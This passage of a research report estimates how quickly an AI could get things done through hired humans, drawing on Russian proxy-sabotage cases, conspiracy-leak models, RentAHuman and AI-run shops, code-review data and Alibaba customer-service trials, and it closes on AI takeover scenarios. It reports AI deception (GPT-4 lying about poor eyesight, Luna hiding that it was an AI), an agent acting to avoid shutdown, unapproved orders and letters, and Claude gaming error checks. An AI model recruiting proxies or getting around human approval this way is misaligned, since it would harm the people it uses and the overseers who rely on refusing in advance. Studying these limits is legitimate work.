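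The failure rate is therefore at least 19 per cent, and would be higher if it included jobs done badly, such as the car fire for which Lavrynovych earned nothing. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) describes two attempts to burn equipment at the same Lithuanian manufacturer in September 2024. In the second, the men travelled from Spain but failed to set the equipment alight.

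RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from a British defence institute, points out that even an unsuccessful attack can frighten people and use up police time, which may be all the sponsor wants. Failure is more serious for a plan in which each step depends on the result of the last. If each of ten steps in a row had the same 81 per cent chance of success as the listed attacks, and one failure ended the plan, all ten would succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. An AI could repeat a failed step instead, but it would have to wait again and would probably need new people.

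By February 2026 the list had grown to 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators. About 90 per cent had acted with at least one other person, so coordination added some delay to most jobs. Around half had travelled to the country for the job and left immediately afterwards. Some escaped, including two suspects who fled to Belarus after an explosion on a Polish railway line in November 2025. Police detained several other suspects in that case.

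The arrest times in the London cases are probably shorter than usual, since cases involving the prime minister's house or a large warehouse fire attract many detectives. In Latvia, a group carried out an arson attack in autumn 2023, and the authorities detained three of its four members only in spring 2025, about a year and a half later. The fourth was already in prison for something else. Any average arrest time would also leave out people whom the police never identify.

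The lists miss incidents of both kinds. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its update, 29 happened before the first report's cut-off but came to light only later. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but ICCT could attribute only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years, because investigators rarely find out who was responsible. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Hybrid War on Europe Runs on Criminals* reports that security services keep many foiled plots secret, so the lists miss those too. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than 19 per cent.

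The evidence still indicates that people can carry out a single act before police intervene. In these cases, people agreed and acted within a day, and the first arrest came days or weeks later, too late to prevent the fire. Earl's second plot needed more time and the same organiser, and police stopped it before it was carried out. An AI that relied on hired strangers would likewise have more trouble with a plan that required them to stay out of custody for months than with one quick job.

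### How long large groups keep secrets

Arrests can expose a plan, and so can participants who talk. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a conspiracy can last before someone reveals it, deliberately or by accident. He wanted to test popular claims, such as that the moon landings were fake, and concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable.

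According to Inverse, a plot in Grimes's model can involve at most 2,521 people if it has to last five years, fewer than 1,000 if it has to last ten, and at most 125 if it has to last a century. The first and last limits both come to about 12,500 person-years of secrecy (people multiplied by years). At that point the chance of exposure in the model reaches 5 per cent, which implies about one leak for every 240,000 person-years.

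At that rate, a group of thirty people would have roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exposed within a month. In the phishing exercises, by contrast, a fifth of employees reported a suspicious message. Grimes deliberately used generous assumptions about people's ability to keep secrets, to show that the popular theories fail even then. His rate is therefore too favourable to the conspirators to use as a forecast for recruits who have just met.

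Grimes also based the rate on only three real scandals, and Law Street Media lists how long each took to come out. Among them, the Tuskegee experiment, in which American researchers withheld treatment from men with syphilis, took 25 years, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence took six. Nobody can count the conspiracies that have never been exposed, so the sample leaves them out. This makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, while the generous assumptions have the opposite effect.

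Critics also found fault with the mathematics. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agrees that more people and more time make exposure likelier, but endorses a finding by another critic, Robbins, that a basic error at the start spoils the whole model. A flaw is visible in the results themselves. Grimes calculated that a moon-landing hoax would come out after three years and eight months, a vaccination conspiracy after three years and two months, and a suppressed cancer cure after three years and three months. The three times are so similar partly because of his formula:

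1. It takes the chance that at least one person talks in a given year, which can never exceed 1.
2. It then treats that chance as the average number of leaks per year.
3. Even an unlimited number of people therefore produce only one leak a year on average, and the chance of exposure, 1 − e^(−t) after t years, takes three years to reach 95 per cent.

At Grimes's own rate per person, a million conspirators should produce about four leaks a year, and the chance of exposure should reach 95 per cent after about nine months. The flaw hardly affects groups of a few hundred, because their chance of a leak in a year is almost the same as their average number of leaks per year.

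A plan with a definite goal has to stay secret only until the goal is reached. *Can You Keep a Secret*, a philosophical article on the "argument from loose lips", quotes a definition that Grimes adopted, in which powerful people conceal their role "at least until their aims are accomplished". By that standard, a leak stops a plan only if it reaches someone who can act on it before the last step. Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in contact with Earl, knew part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire, but he told nobody who could have prevented it.

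## AI agents that already hire and direct people

Dylan Earl took his orders for the London warehouse fire from people he dealt with online. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can now hire strangers online too, mostly for harmless errands. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 for this purpose, and several companies and researchers have let agents run shops or organise events with human helpers. Hardly anyone has timed these jobs from start to finish, but there are records of how many people came forward, how few of them got the work, and what went wrong afterwards.

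### From posting a task to paying for it

An agent can connect to RentAHuman through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI systems to outside tools, or through an ordinary programming interface. For the agent, hiring a person resembles calling an external service, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The agent can search workers' profiles by skill, location and hourly rate and book one of them (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*). It can also post a listing, which the site calls a bounty, and let people apply.

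The site holds the requester's fee in escrow until the requester approves the work. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* summarizes the process as prompt, match, proof and payment.

| Step | What the agent does | What it may have to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | States the task, the place, the fee and the proof it wants | Very little |
| Matching | Searches profiles or reads applications, then picks someone | People to notice the listing and apply, and the chosen worker to reply |
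| Work | Answers any questions | The worker's action time |
| Proof | Compares the photo, video or report with the request | The worker to send it, and to send more if it falls short |
| Payment | Approves the work, so that the site releases the fee | The site's staff, if the two sides disagree |

The agent can do its part of this in seconds. One account that Mehta and Deshkumar examined posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. The site also lets the agent's owner choose the worker instead of the agent, which may add a wait. Disputes add another wait because the company settles them by hand, according to a WIRED report cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*.

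### Many applicants, few hires

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the launch. The median listing offered $25 per worker and had received 29 applications. 
The listings were mostly still open (168, or 55 per cent), while 50 had been cancelled, 39 were assigned to someone, 37 (12 per cent) were marked completed and 9 were partially filled.

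A listing can offer many places. One that pays people a dollar each to follow a social media account may have room for 500 of them. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, and workers had filled 295 of them, or about 2.4 per cent. The paper's text mistakenly compares the 295 with the number of listings and so reports that 97.4 per cent of listings were at least partly filled. Its breakdown by channel gives a third fill rate, 0.8 per cent. By either of the lower figures, very few places had a worker.

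The fill rate overstates how hard it is to hire one person, because a few very large listings account for most of the unfilled places. By their status labels, 48 listings (16 per cent) were assigned or partially filled. The share would be 28 per cent if every listing marked completed had also found a worker.

That assumption is generous, since 35 of the 37 completed listings show no place filled. A requester can close a listing by hand whether or not anyone was hired. Some may have changed their minds or settled the matter outside the site. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some took the work without paying. One of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A single job cannot show how common this is, but it does show that the label "completed" is poor evidence of completed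 work.

A shortage of willing people does not explain the low numbers. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening, about 45 for each place on offer, and it now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Registering commits people to nothing, though, and Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000. Applications are better evidence of willingness. The paper gives a total of 50,953 in its text and 29,953 in its breakdown by channel. Even the lower figure is more than two applications for every place and about a hundred for every place filled. Landes also describes a $40 job for one person to collect a parcel from a post office, which drew 30 applicants but which nobody had done.

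About a third of the listings (99) reached the site through MCP or the programming interface. People can also use these channels, so an AI may not have posted all 99, and a bot that operates a web browser would count as a human visitor. People who viewed these listings applied almost as often as people who viewed the others (4.8 per cent of views against 5.5 per cent), but the share of places that requesters filled was only about a third as large. This is little evidence of whether people mind working for an AI, because all 99 listings carried the label "human" and applicants had no reliable way to tell whether an AI had posted them.

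Some listings sought help with fraud, impersonation and other abuse, which basic screening could have caught.

News reports sometimes overstate the size of the market. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job advertisements, but that is probably the number of places available, not the number of advertisements. It also describes a successful errand in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

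### Proof, labels and missing times

Iman YeckehZaare of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected a larger set of listings on 31 May 2026 for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Of the 779 that advertised a task, 676 (87 per cent) were labelled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from people who run or use agents. The labels can't show how much an AI decided in each case, because users or the site assign them, and in February every programmatic listing was labelled as human.

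Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. The reason is again unknown, and cancellation doesn't necessarily mean that a listing failed.

The paper's main subject is what workers must do to prove that they have finished:

- 58 per cent of listings asked for written confirmation, 37 per cent for a photo and 27 per cent for a video.
- 31 per cent asked for something that identified the worker.
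- 19 per cent asked for work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion.
- 71 per cent asked for at least two kinds of evidence.

Some proof that a task was done takes almost no time to provide. A worker who is measuring a desk can photograph the tape measure as she goes. But a worker may also have to travel somewhere just to photograph the result of a task she did at home, and repeated checks can stretch a short job over days. Written confirmation is quick to send but easy to fake. To be more certain, an agent has to ask for evidence that takes the worker longer to produce or reveals more about her, which gives her a reason to hesitate before applying.

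Proof that a task was done may matter more when an agent is hiring. Of the 72 listings with an agent or bot label, 75 per cent involved acting in the physical world, compared with 45 per cent of those with a human label, and 57 per cent asked for a photo, compared with 35 per cent. However, the 72 listings came from only 20 account names, and 30 of the listings were for fieldwork, so they may reflect the habits of a few requesters.

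The site's public data do not show when a worker finished or whether the requester paid, so neither study could measure the time from posting to completion, which would be the most useful figure here. Individual jobs give an idea of the action time alone. Pérez Colomé describes one in Porto, where somebody earned €9 for walking in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. In Budapest, somebody earned $70 for holding up a sign for two hours. The sign said that an AI had hired the person holding it, although the client was an artist trying out the site.

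### Two days as a hired human

The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried the site as a worker. He offered his time for only $5 an hour, but with so many profiles to choose from, no agent contacted him.

Rogers then started applying for work. He never heard back about a $10 job that involved listening to a podcast and posting about it. Next, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and e-mailed him as well, which put him off. The agent could write a reminder in a second, but the reminders did not help Rogers decide whether he wanted to take part in a publicity stunt. An agent that sends reminders this often may lose people who would have agreed if given more time.

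His third attempt was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. While he was in a taxi to collect them, his contact changed the meeting point. When he reached the new one, he learned that the flyers were not ready and that he should come back in the afternoon. After two days he had earned nothing.

In the flyer job, Rogers was ready and the requester was not, so a faster reply from him would not have shortened the wait. The job also cost him a taxi fare, and a worker who loses money on one job is likely to be more careful about the next. Workers also have legal reasons to be careful. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, and that nobody wrote contract or labour law for such an employer. An unpaid worker may have trouble establishing whom to pursue.

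### Shops and a café with an AI manager

A shop needs the same people every day, which removes most of the searching for workers. In an early trial in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents real businesses to run, had an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic, Claudius could search the web, contact wholesalers and send e-mails asking for physical help. Andon Labs staff came periodically to restock the shop. Claudius could order a new drink at any hour, but customers could not buy it until a staff member had put it in the refrigerator.

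In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Within five minutes of starting, Luna had profiles on three job sites and live job advertisements, according to Claw Times, which cites the company's account. Luna interviewed candidates and hired two full-time workers. Claw Times adds that Luna did not tell them it was an AI, so the fact that they took the jobs doesn't show that people are happy to have an AI as a manager.

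Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna found tradesmen to renovate the premises fairly easily, since it only had to write an e-mail and pay the invoice, but that job interviews were its weak point. An established decorator already has a reputation and a price, and the customer can inspect the finished work, whereas an employer has to judge from a conversation whether a shop assistant will be reliable for months.

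Andon Labs also spared its workers from having to decide whether to trust unknown software with their wages, a problem that RentAHuman leaves to its users. According to Fortune (2026), the company formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. An agent without a company behind it could not offer them the same assurance, even if it ran the shop well.

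Less than two weeks after the shop opened, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. A post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, states that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turns to its board when a tool breaks, it lacks some ability, or it is unsure about strategy. Those exceptions may be few, but an order that depends on a broken tool still has to wait for someone to deal with the problem.

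Andon Labs then opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Many cafés need such permits, so officials already had a procedure for them.

Several of the café's problems began with Mona and then reached the staff. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. The two exchanges achieved nothing, but they took little time because the baristas were on site and knew their equipment. A stranger hired for a single errand might have discovered the problem only after crossing the city.

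According to Sprudge, Mona also sometimes missed the bakery's ordering deadline, and the staff then had to take sandwiches off the menu for the day. A daily deadline can turn a small delay into a much longer one, even for a fast agent, if it loses track of the time. If the bakery takes orders until four o'clock, an order placed at one minute past four leaves the café without sandwiches for a whole day.

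Mona often wrote to the baristas outside working hours. This saves the agent time only if they answer before their next shift, which means working unpaid, and they may not put up with that for long.

### Cass and the Manchester meetup

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave their agent more freedom. They built it with OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, gave it e-mail, social media accounts and a payment card, and let it run for about two weeks. It named itself Cassandra, or Cass. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes what it did.

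When asked to report a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich, Cass found the right address and sent a complaint. It also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with her name, which she had not asked it to do. The complaint shows how easily an agent can get a request to an official, but a road crew has to fill the hole.

Cass's next task was to buy 50 paperclips. It found a bargain but could not get past the seller's checks for bots, and the attempt cost more than $100 in AI usage. The checks, rather than a slow person, stopped the purchase, and a human helper might have finished it in a few minutes. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers had the model seek this kind of help by asking a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and helped after the model falsely claimed to have poor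 eyesight. The testers handled parts of the process themselves, so the episode is now mainly of historical interest.

Cass also designed a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opened an online shop. Fry's team then told Cass they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by nine the next morning. It wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, approached the Science Museum in London and sent many messages and posts, but it sold nothing.

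The deadline left people little time to respond. A museum would need someone to read the offer, look at the mug and agree to stock it, and few museums do that overnight. But a customer could have bought a mug online in minutes, so the failure also reflects how few people wanted one or had reason to trust the shop. Cass sent many more messages but got no answer from anyone who mattered.

The same agent was too trusting when Fry wrote to it under another name. Fry claimed that it would lose its memory unless it revealed everything, and it handed over its passwords and then posted them on a public website. An agent that hires strangers has to exchange information with them, and if any of them can persuade it to reveal its passwords, its owner has good reason to restrict what it may do alone.

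Another group of OpenClaw agents helped organise an evening for people interested in the software. OpenClaw Manchester (2026) advertised the event, held in a hotel on 1 April, as entirely the work of an agent called Gaskell. A 19-year-old student, Khubair Nazir, ran the project. According to Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, another agent lost its access to e-mail after it placed a catering order for £1,426 that nobody had approved. Ordering without asking was faster, but afterwards the agent needed a person or another agent to send its e-mails.

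### Are these only the problems of a new market?

In nearly all of these cases, someone was willing to do the work, and the delay came at other stages. Requesters did not choose among their applicants, changed the arrangements, or gave instructions that made no sense. Workers could not tell whether they would get paid, and owners cut off agents that had overstepped. Most of the evidence comes from anecdotes and one website. People tend to tell the funny stories, and they have no reason to write an article about a job that a worker answered in forty minutes and did in an hour. The cases therefore show what can go wrong better than they show how time was typically spent.

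Someone who expects AI to act quickly through people could argue that these problems are temporary. More than half of the February listings dated from the site's launch week, and two were jokes that offered about a million dollars. Claudius and Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. And 37.5 per cent of listings paid less than $10, so requesters could expect little in return.

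Some delays come from the agents' own weaknesses, and these should shrink as AI improves. A better model should not plan on boiled eggs from a kitchen without a stove, and it should keep track of the bakery's deadline. It could also read 29 applications and choose one within seconds.

Low pay is a less convincing explanation. There were already far more applications than hires, and 30 people were ready to fetch the parcel for $40. Higher pay would mostly have attracted more applicants.

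On RentAHuman, 16 to 28 per cent of listings found someone, close to the 27 per cent on Freelancer.com, an established site with human employers. The newness of the market therefore explains less of the low rate than it seems to. The comparison is rough, since many of the February listings were still open and could have found someone later. People also post jobs they are not sure they want done, so an AI that really needs a desk measured might find someone much more often than either average suggests.

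Trust is harder to speed up. Ratings could help both sides, but workers and agents earn them one finished job at a time. An agent can inspect a photo in a second and still not know whether it shows the right desk. The teams that received false balloon sightings had a similar problem. The agent can pay a second worker to check the first, but this adds another person's response latency and action time. It can also accept the risk, which is reasonable for a $25 errand but much less so for a step that the rest of a plan depends on.

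With a capable agent, a fair fee and a worker who trusts the site, the desk errand would probably take about as long as on any other gig platform. The owner could shorten it a little further by letting the agent choose the worker and approve the payment without asking. After the catering order in Manchester, the organisers instead required more human approval.

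## Workplace studies of what happens when AI takes over human steps

Many employers are doing the opposite of the Manchester organisers and giving AI work that their staff used to do. Their records can show whether a process gets faster when AI takes over some steps, or whether the work just waits longer for the next person.

### Five steps and one remaining clerk

Suppose an insurer settles claims in five steps, each with its own clerk. Eight claims arrive on an average day, and each clerk can handle ten. If arrivals and handling times vary at random, a claim spends an average of 1/(10 − 8) days, or half a day, at each desk, mostly waiting in the clerk's in-tray. The whole process takes two and a half days on average.

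An AI then takes over the first four steps and does them in seconds. A claim now takes half a day, 80 per cent less than before. Under Amdahl's law, this is the largest possible saving while the fifth clerk works as before. The saving shrinks if filing becomes easier for customers and more claims reach her desk.

| Claims per day | Average time at the last desk | Saving on the original 2.5 days |
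|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 days | 80% |
| 9 | 1 day | 60% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 20% |
| 9.6 | 2.5 days | None |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing | None |

The insurer now settles 9.6 claims a day, a fifth more than before, but each customer waits as long as when people did every step. A second clerk at the last desk would cut that wait from two and a half days to about an hour, counting eight working hours to a day. Further automation of the first four steps would not shorten it.

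### Code that waits for a reviewer

Software companies keep good records of how human steps limit AI's speed. A developer usually submits a pull request, a proposed change to a program that a colleague reviews before it merges into the shared code. AI can now write the change in minutes, but the colleague still needs time to read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. It uses records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review.

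Individual changes did not get through faster. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for their size. After June 2025, those that the company had labelled as AI-written took 22 per cent longer from the first saved version to the end of review:

- The time from the first saved version to submission was about 3 per cent shorter.
- The wait for a person's first review was 15 per cent longer.
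- The time from that review to the end was 20 per cent longer.

These figures leave out the time before the first saved version, when AI may have saved much more time. The AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways the records don't show.

The company eventually reduced its delays by sending a smaller share of the work to people. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people still did more reviewing than before, and the number of pull requests with comments rose by roughly two thirds.

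Changes that got a careful human review stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from start to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Across all merged changes, the same threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more changes were skipping the slow review queue.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues point out that this measure misses unnoticed defects and code that is hard to maintain, so it rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline.

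If the company had insisted on careful human review of every change, the queue could have kept growing. If 100 changes arrive each day and reviewers clear 80, the backlog after 20 working days is 400, and a new change waits five days for its turn. The backlog also creates work, because a change that waits too long may no longer fit code that others have since altered. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a programmer, reports more than 2,500 open pull requests at OpenClaw, the project whose software ran Cass. It also describes how another project, Pi, protects its reviewers by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, though this presumably means some useful changes are never read.

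AI can also help with reviewing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in the summer of 2026. Of those surveyed, 68 per cent said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11 per cent said slower. But 56 per cent found it harder to keep up with the volume than before AI-written code, while 22 per cent found it easier. People who used AI for reviewing had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so the tools probably didn't cause the trouble, though they hadn't removed it.

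Part of the reviewers' extra work came from authors who had not read their own code. Some could not explain why the AI had done something, and others passed the reviewer's comments to the AI and sent back whatever it produced. One reviewer said of authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". The most popular remedy was to have authors, or their AI tools, check a change before asking a colleague to review it.

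By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from five AI agents merged faster on average than those from human developers, perhaps because the agents attempted less. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite also found faster merging but a lower acceptance rate, and average merge times leave out rejected pull requests. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from a vendor, Faros AI, that resemble those of He and colleagues: teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, and review time rose by 91 per cent.

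### How Bun and GitHub rewrote their software

Two projects in 2026 needed far less human attention per line of code. In one, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He did this in 11 days by supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). The original had 535,496 lines, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

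Sumner spent about three hours agreeing with Claude on rules for the translation, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code for faults. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the process when something went wrong. At one point Claude was leaving functions empty to get rid of error messages. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and Claude stopped doing this within hours.

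He could work this way because Bun already had automatic tests that made more than a million checks and worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Claude could check a piece of code by running a test instead of asking a person and waiting for the answer. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Asking a human reviewer about each of those failures would have required hundreds of answers.

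Sumner also decided by himself when to merge. He mentions no committee or outside approval in his account. Users could stay with the old version, so the project did not need their agreement.

The tests missed some faults. The rewrite introduced 19 known ones, all of which the team later fixed. One made a feature break in the version that users get, though it worked in the version that developers test. Sumner merged the code on 14 May but did not consider it ready for release. On 8 July users could still get it only as a preview, although Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been using it since June. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in how the rewrite is judged. The estimate of a year is also his own. It may even be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a planned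 nine-month rewrite can take more than two years because other developers keep adding features to the old program that the new one must then copy, a problem that an 11-day rewrite largely avoids.

GitHub used AI to rewrite the software behind its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before AI agents. Headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI usage, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automatic tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions.

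Bun's new code came to about 780,000 lines, similar to GitHub's, but GitHub took about nine times as long. Human review may explain some of the difference, but GitHub also replaced its software piece by piece while customers were using it, whereas Bun's users were still waiting for a finished release 66 days after the work began. If all of GitHub's new code went through the 128 pull requests, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, compared with a median of 61 at the company that He and colleagues studied. GitHub's reviewers probably read such large changes less closely and relied heavily on the tests.

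OpenAI reports that three engineers directing its Codex agent built new software from an empty project, merging roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months.

An AI that works through people can rarely count on these conditions. It can test code thousands of times an hour, but it can't run a test to find out whether an official will grant a permit or a stranger will turn up at the shop, so it has to ask them and wait.

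### Job interviews

AI can also take over a conversation that used to need two people. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study by Jabarian and Henkel, which found that job seekers can do better when interviewed by an AI than by a human employer. This is evidence that employers can automate interviews without harming candidates, but it does not show that anyone starts work sooner.

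An AI could interview every applicant on the day they apply, so nobody would have to wait for a recruiter to be free. In the American data on technical jobs, filling a vacancy took about 40 days. If five of those days were spent waiting for an interview, an AI interviewer would shorten the process by an eighth.

When candidates automate their applications, employers have more work. Shahidi and colleagues note that applying now takes so little effort that many firms report several times more applications than in previous years. If an AI interviews all of these people and recommends the same share as before, the manager who makes the final choice gets a list several times as long.

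### Customer service at Alibaba

The best experimental evidence on handovers between AI and people comes from Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, and dealt with all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

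A worker could take over from the AI at any time. A monitoring program also passed chats to a worker when the AI could not solve the problem or the customer seemed upset. The researchers matched each chat that the AI had started with a similar one that a person had handled throughout.

| How the AI's chat went | Share of its chats | Duration compared with a person's chat | Change in rating (scale of 1 to 5) |
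|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.86 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | −0.52 |
| Program handed over a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | None detectable |
| Program handed over an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | −0.93 |

The durations here are converted from differences in logarithms. The paper reports those differences directly as percentages, so it gives the first figure as 64.6 per cent.

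All of the time saved came from the one-third of chats in which no person stepped in. In the rest, customers spent longer than if they had talked to a person from the start. The handover may explain some of this, since the customer had already spent time with the AI. But the AI probably also got stuck on the harder requests, and matching can only partly correct for that.

After taking over a chat, workers replied within about 20 seconds on average, since they were on shift and already watching the screen. Slow replies therefore explain little of the trouble with upset customers. The program tended to hand over these chats late, after the customer had become frustrated, and workers then wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. These customers were also six percentage points more likely to come back about the same problem within a week.

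Across all standard requests, chats became about 15 per cent shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points. Overall, chats became only about 3 per cent shorter, because standard requests made up just 5.8 per cent of the total. Even an AI that answered every standard request instantly would have cut average chat time by only about 6 per cent, assuming those chats were of average length. The workers gave some of the attention they saved to the chats that the AI could not handle. They switched away from these chats less often, and the chats became slightly shorter and got slightly better ratings.

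A short chat does not always solve the customer's problem. Customers came back about the same problem within a week after 43 per cent of all chats, and the AI made no clear difference to that rate overall. The AI had the abilities of a mid-2024 model, and a current one could probably finish more chats alone. It is less certain that customers would like it better, since they gave low ratings even to chats in which the AI seems to have solved the problem as often as a person would.

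### Three ways to shorten the last person's step

The most drastic remedy is to remove the person, which eliminates their response latency, action time and queue. Newman and colleagues mention a company, StrongDM, that forbids human review in its instructions to coding agents. But the person can then no longer catch mistakes or say no. Reviewers also learn from what they read, and one told Newman and colleagues that reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that machines cannot be accountable, so as long as someone has to answer for the result, that person will limit the speed. Removing the person may be possible for an employer with a reviewer, but not for an applicant who needs an official's approval.

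A person can instead stay in the process and get help to decide faster. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79 per cent of the developers who answered questions about using AI for review had used it to understand a code change. Such help shortens the reading but not the wait before it. If a permit application waits on an official's desk for nine days and takes her one day to read, a summary that halves the reading time saves half a day out of ten. She may also miss whatever the summary leaves out. More than half of the developers said that AI reviews failed to catch some important problem at least half the time, and 46 per cent worried equally often that they had relied on AI too much. If the AI applying for the permit also writes the summary, the official's approval depends on what that AI includes.

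Approving requests in batches spares the reviewer constant interruptions, so she can get through more requests, but it does not necessarily help the person or AI waiting. If she handles all requests at four o'clock each day, a request that arrives at a random time waits 12 hours on average. Ten unrelated requests can share one session, but a plan with ten successive rounds of approval needs sessions on ten different days. She also has less time to think about each item, and may approve a bad one because the rest of the batch looks fine.

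If she approves afterwards, the AI does not have to wait, but its mistakes can spread before she sees them. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and she checks after every fifty, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one is wrong, and later actions may already depend on it. This may be acceptable for code, which a team can often change back, as Bun's developers did with their 19 faults. It is much riskier for a payment or a demolition. She also loses the power to refuse in advance, and if she objects later, she has to get someone to undo what the AI has done.

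## Takeover scenarios and forecasts that depend on human cooperation

The power to refuse in advance could matter a great deal if an AI tried to take control of the world from people, which researchers call an AI takeover. In most takeover scenarios, people help the AI at some stage. Few scenarios give a timetable for this help, but each includes assumptions about who must cooperate and how soon. Researchers can test those assumptions against records of how people reply, work and decide.

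### Karnofsky's AIs can afford to wait

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by numbers alone. He imagines a company training the first human-level AI around 2036. Training takes about 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computers used for training could therefore do 10^16 seconds of AI work, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

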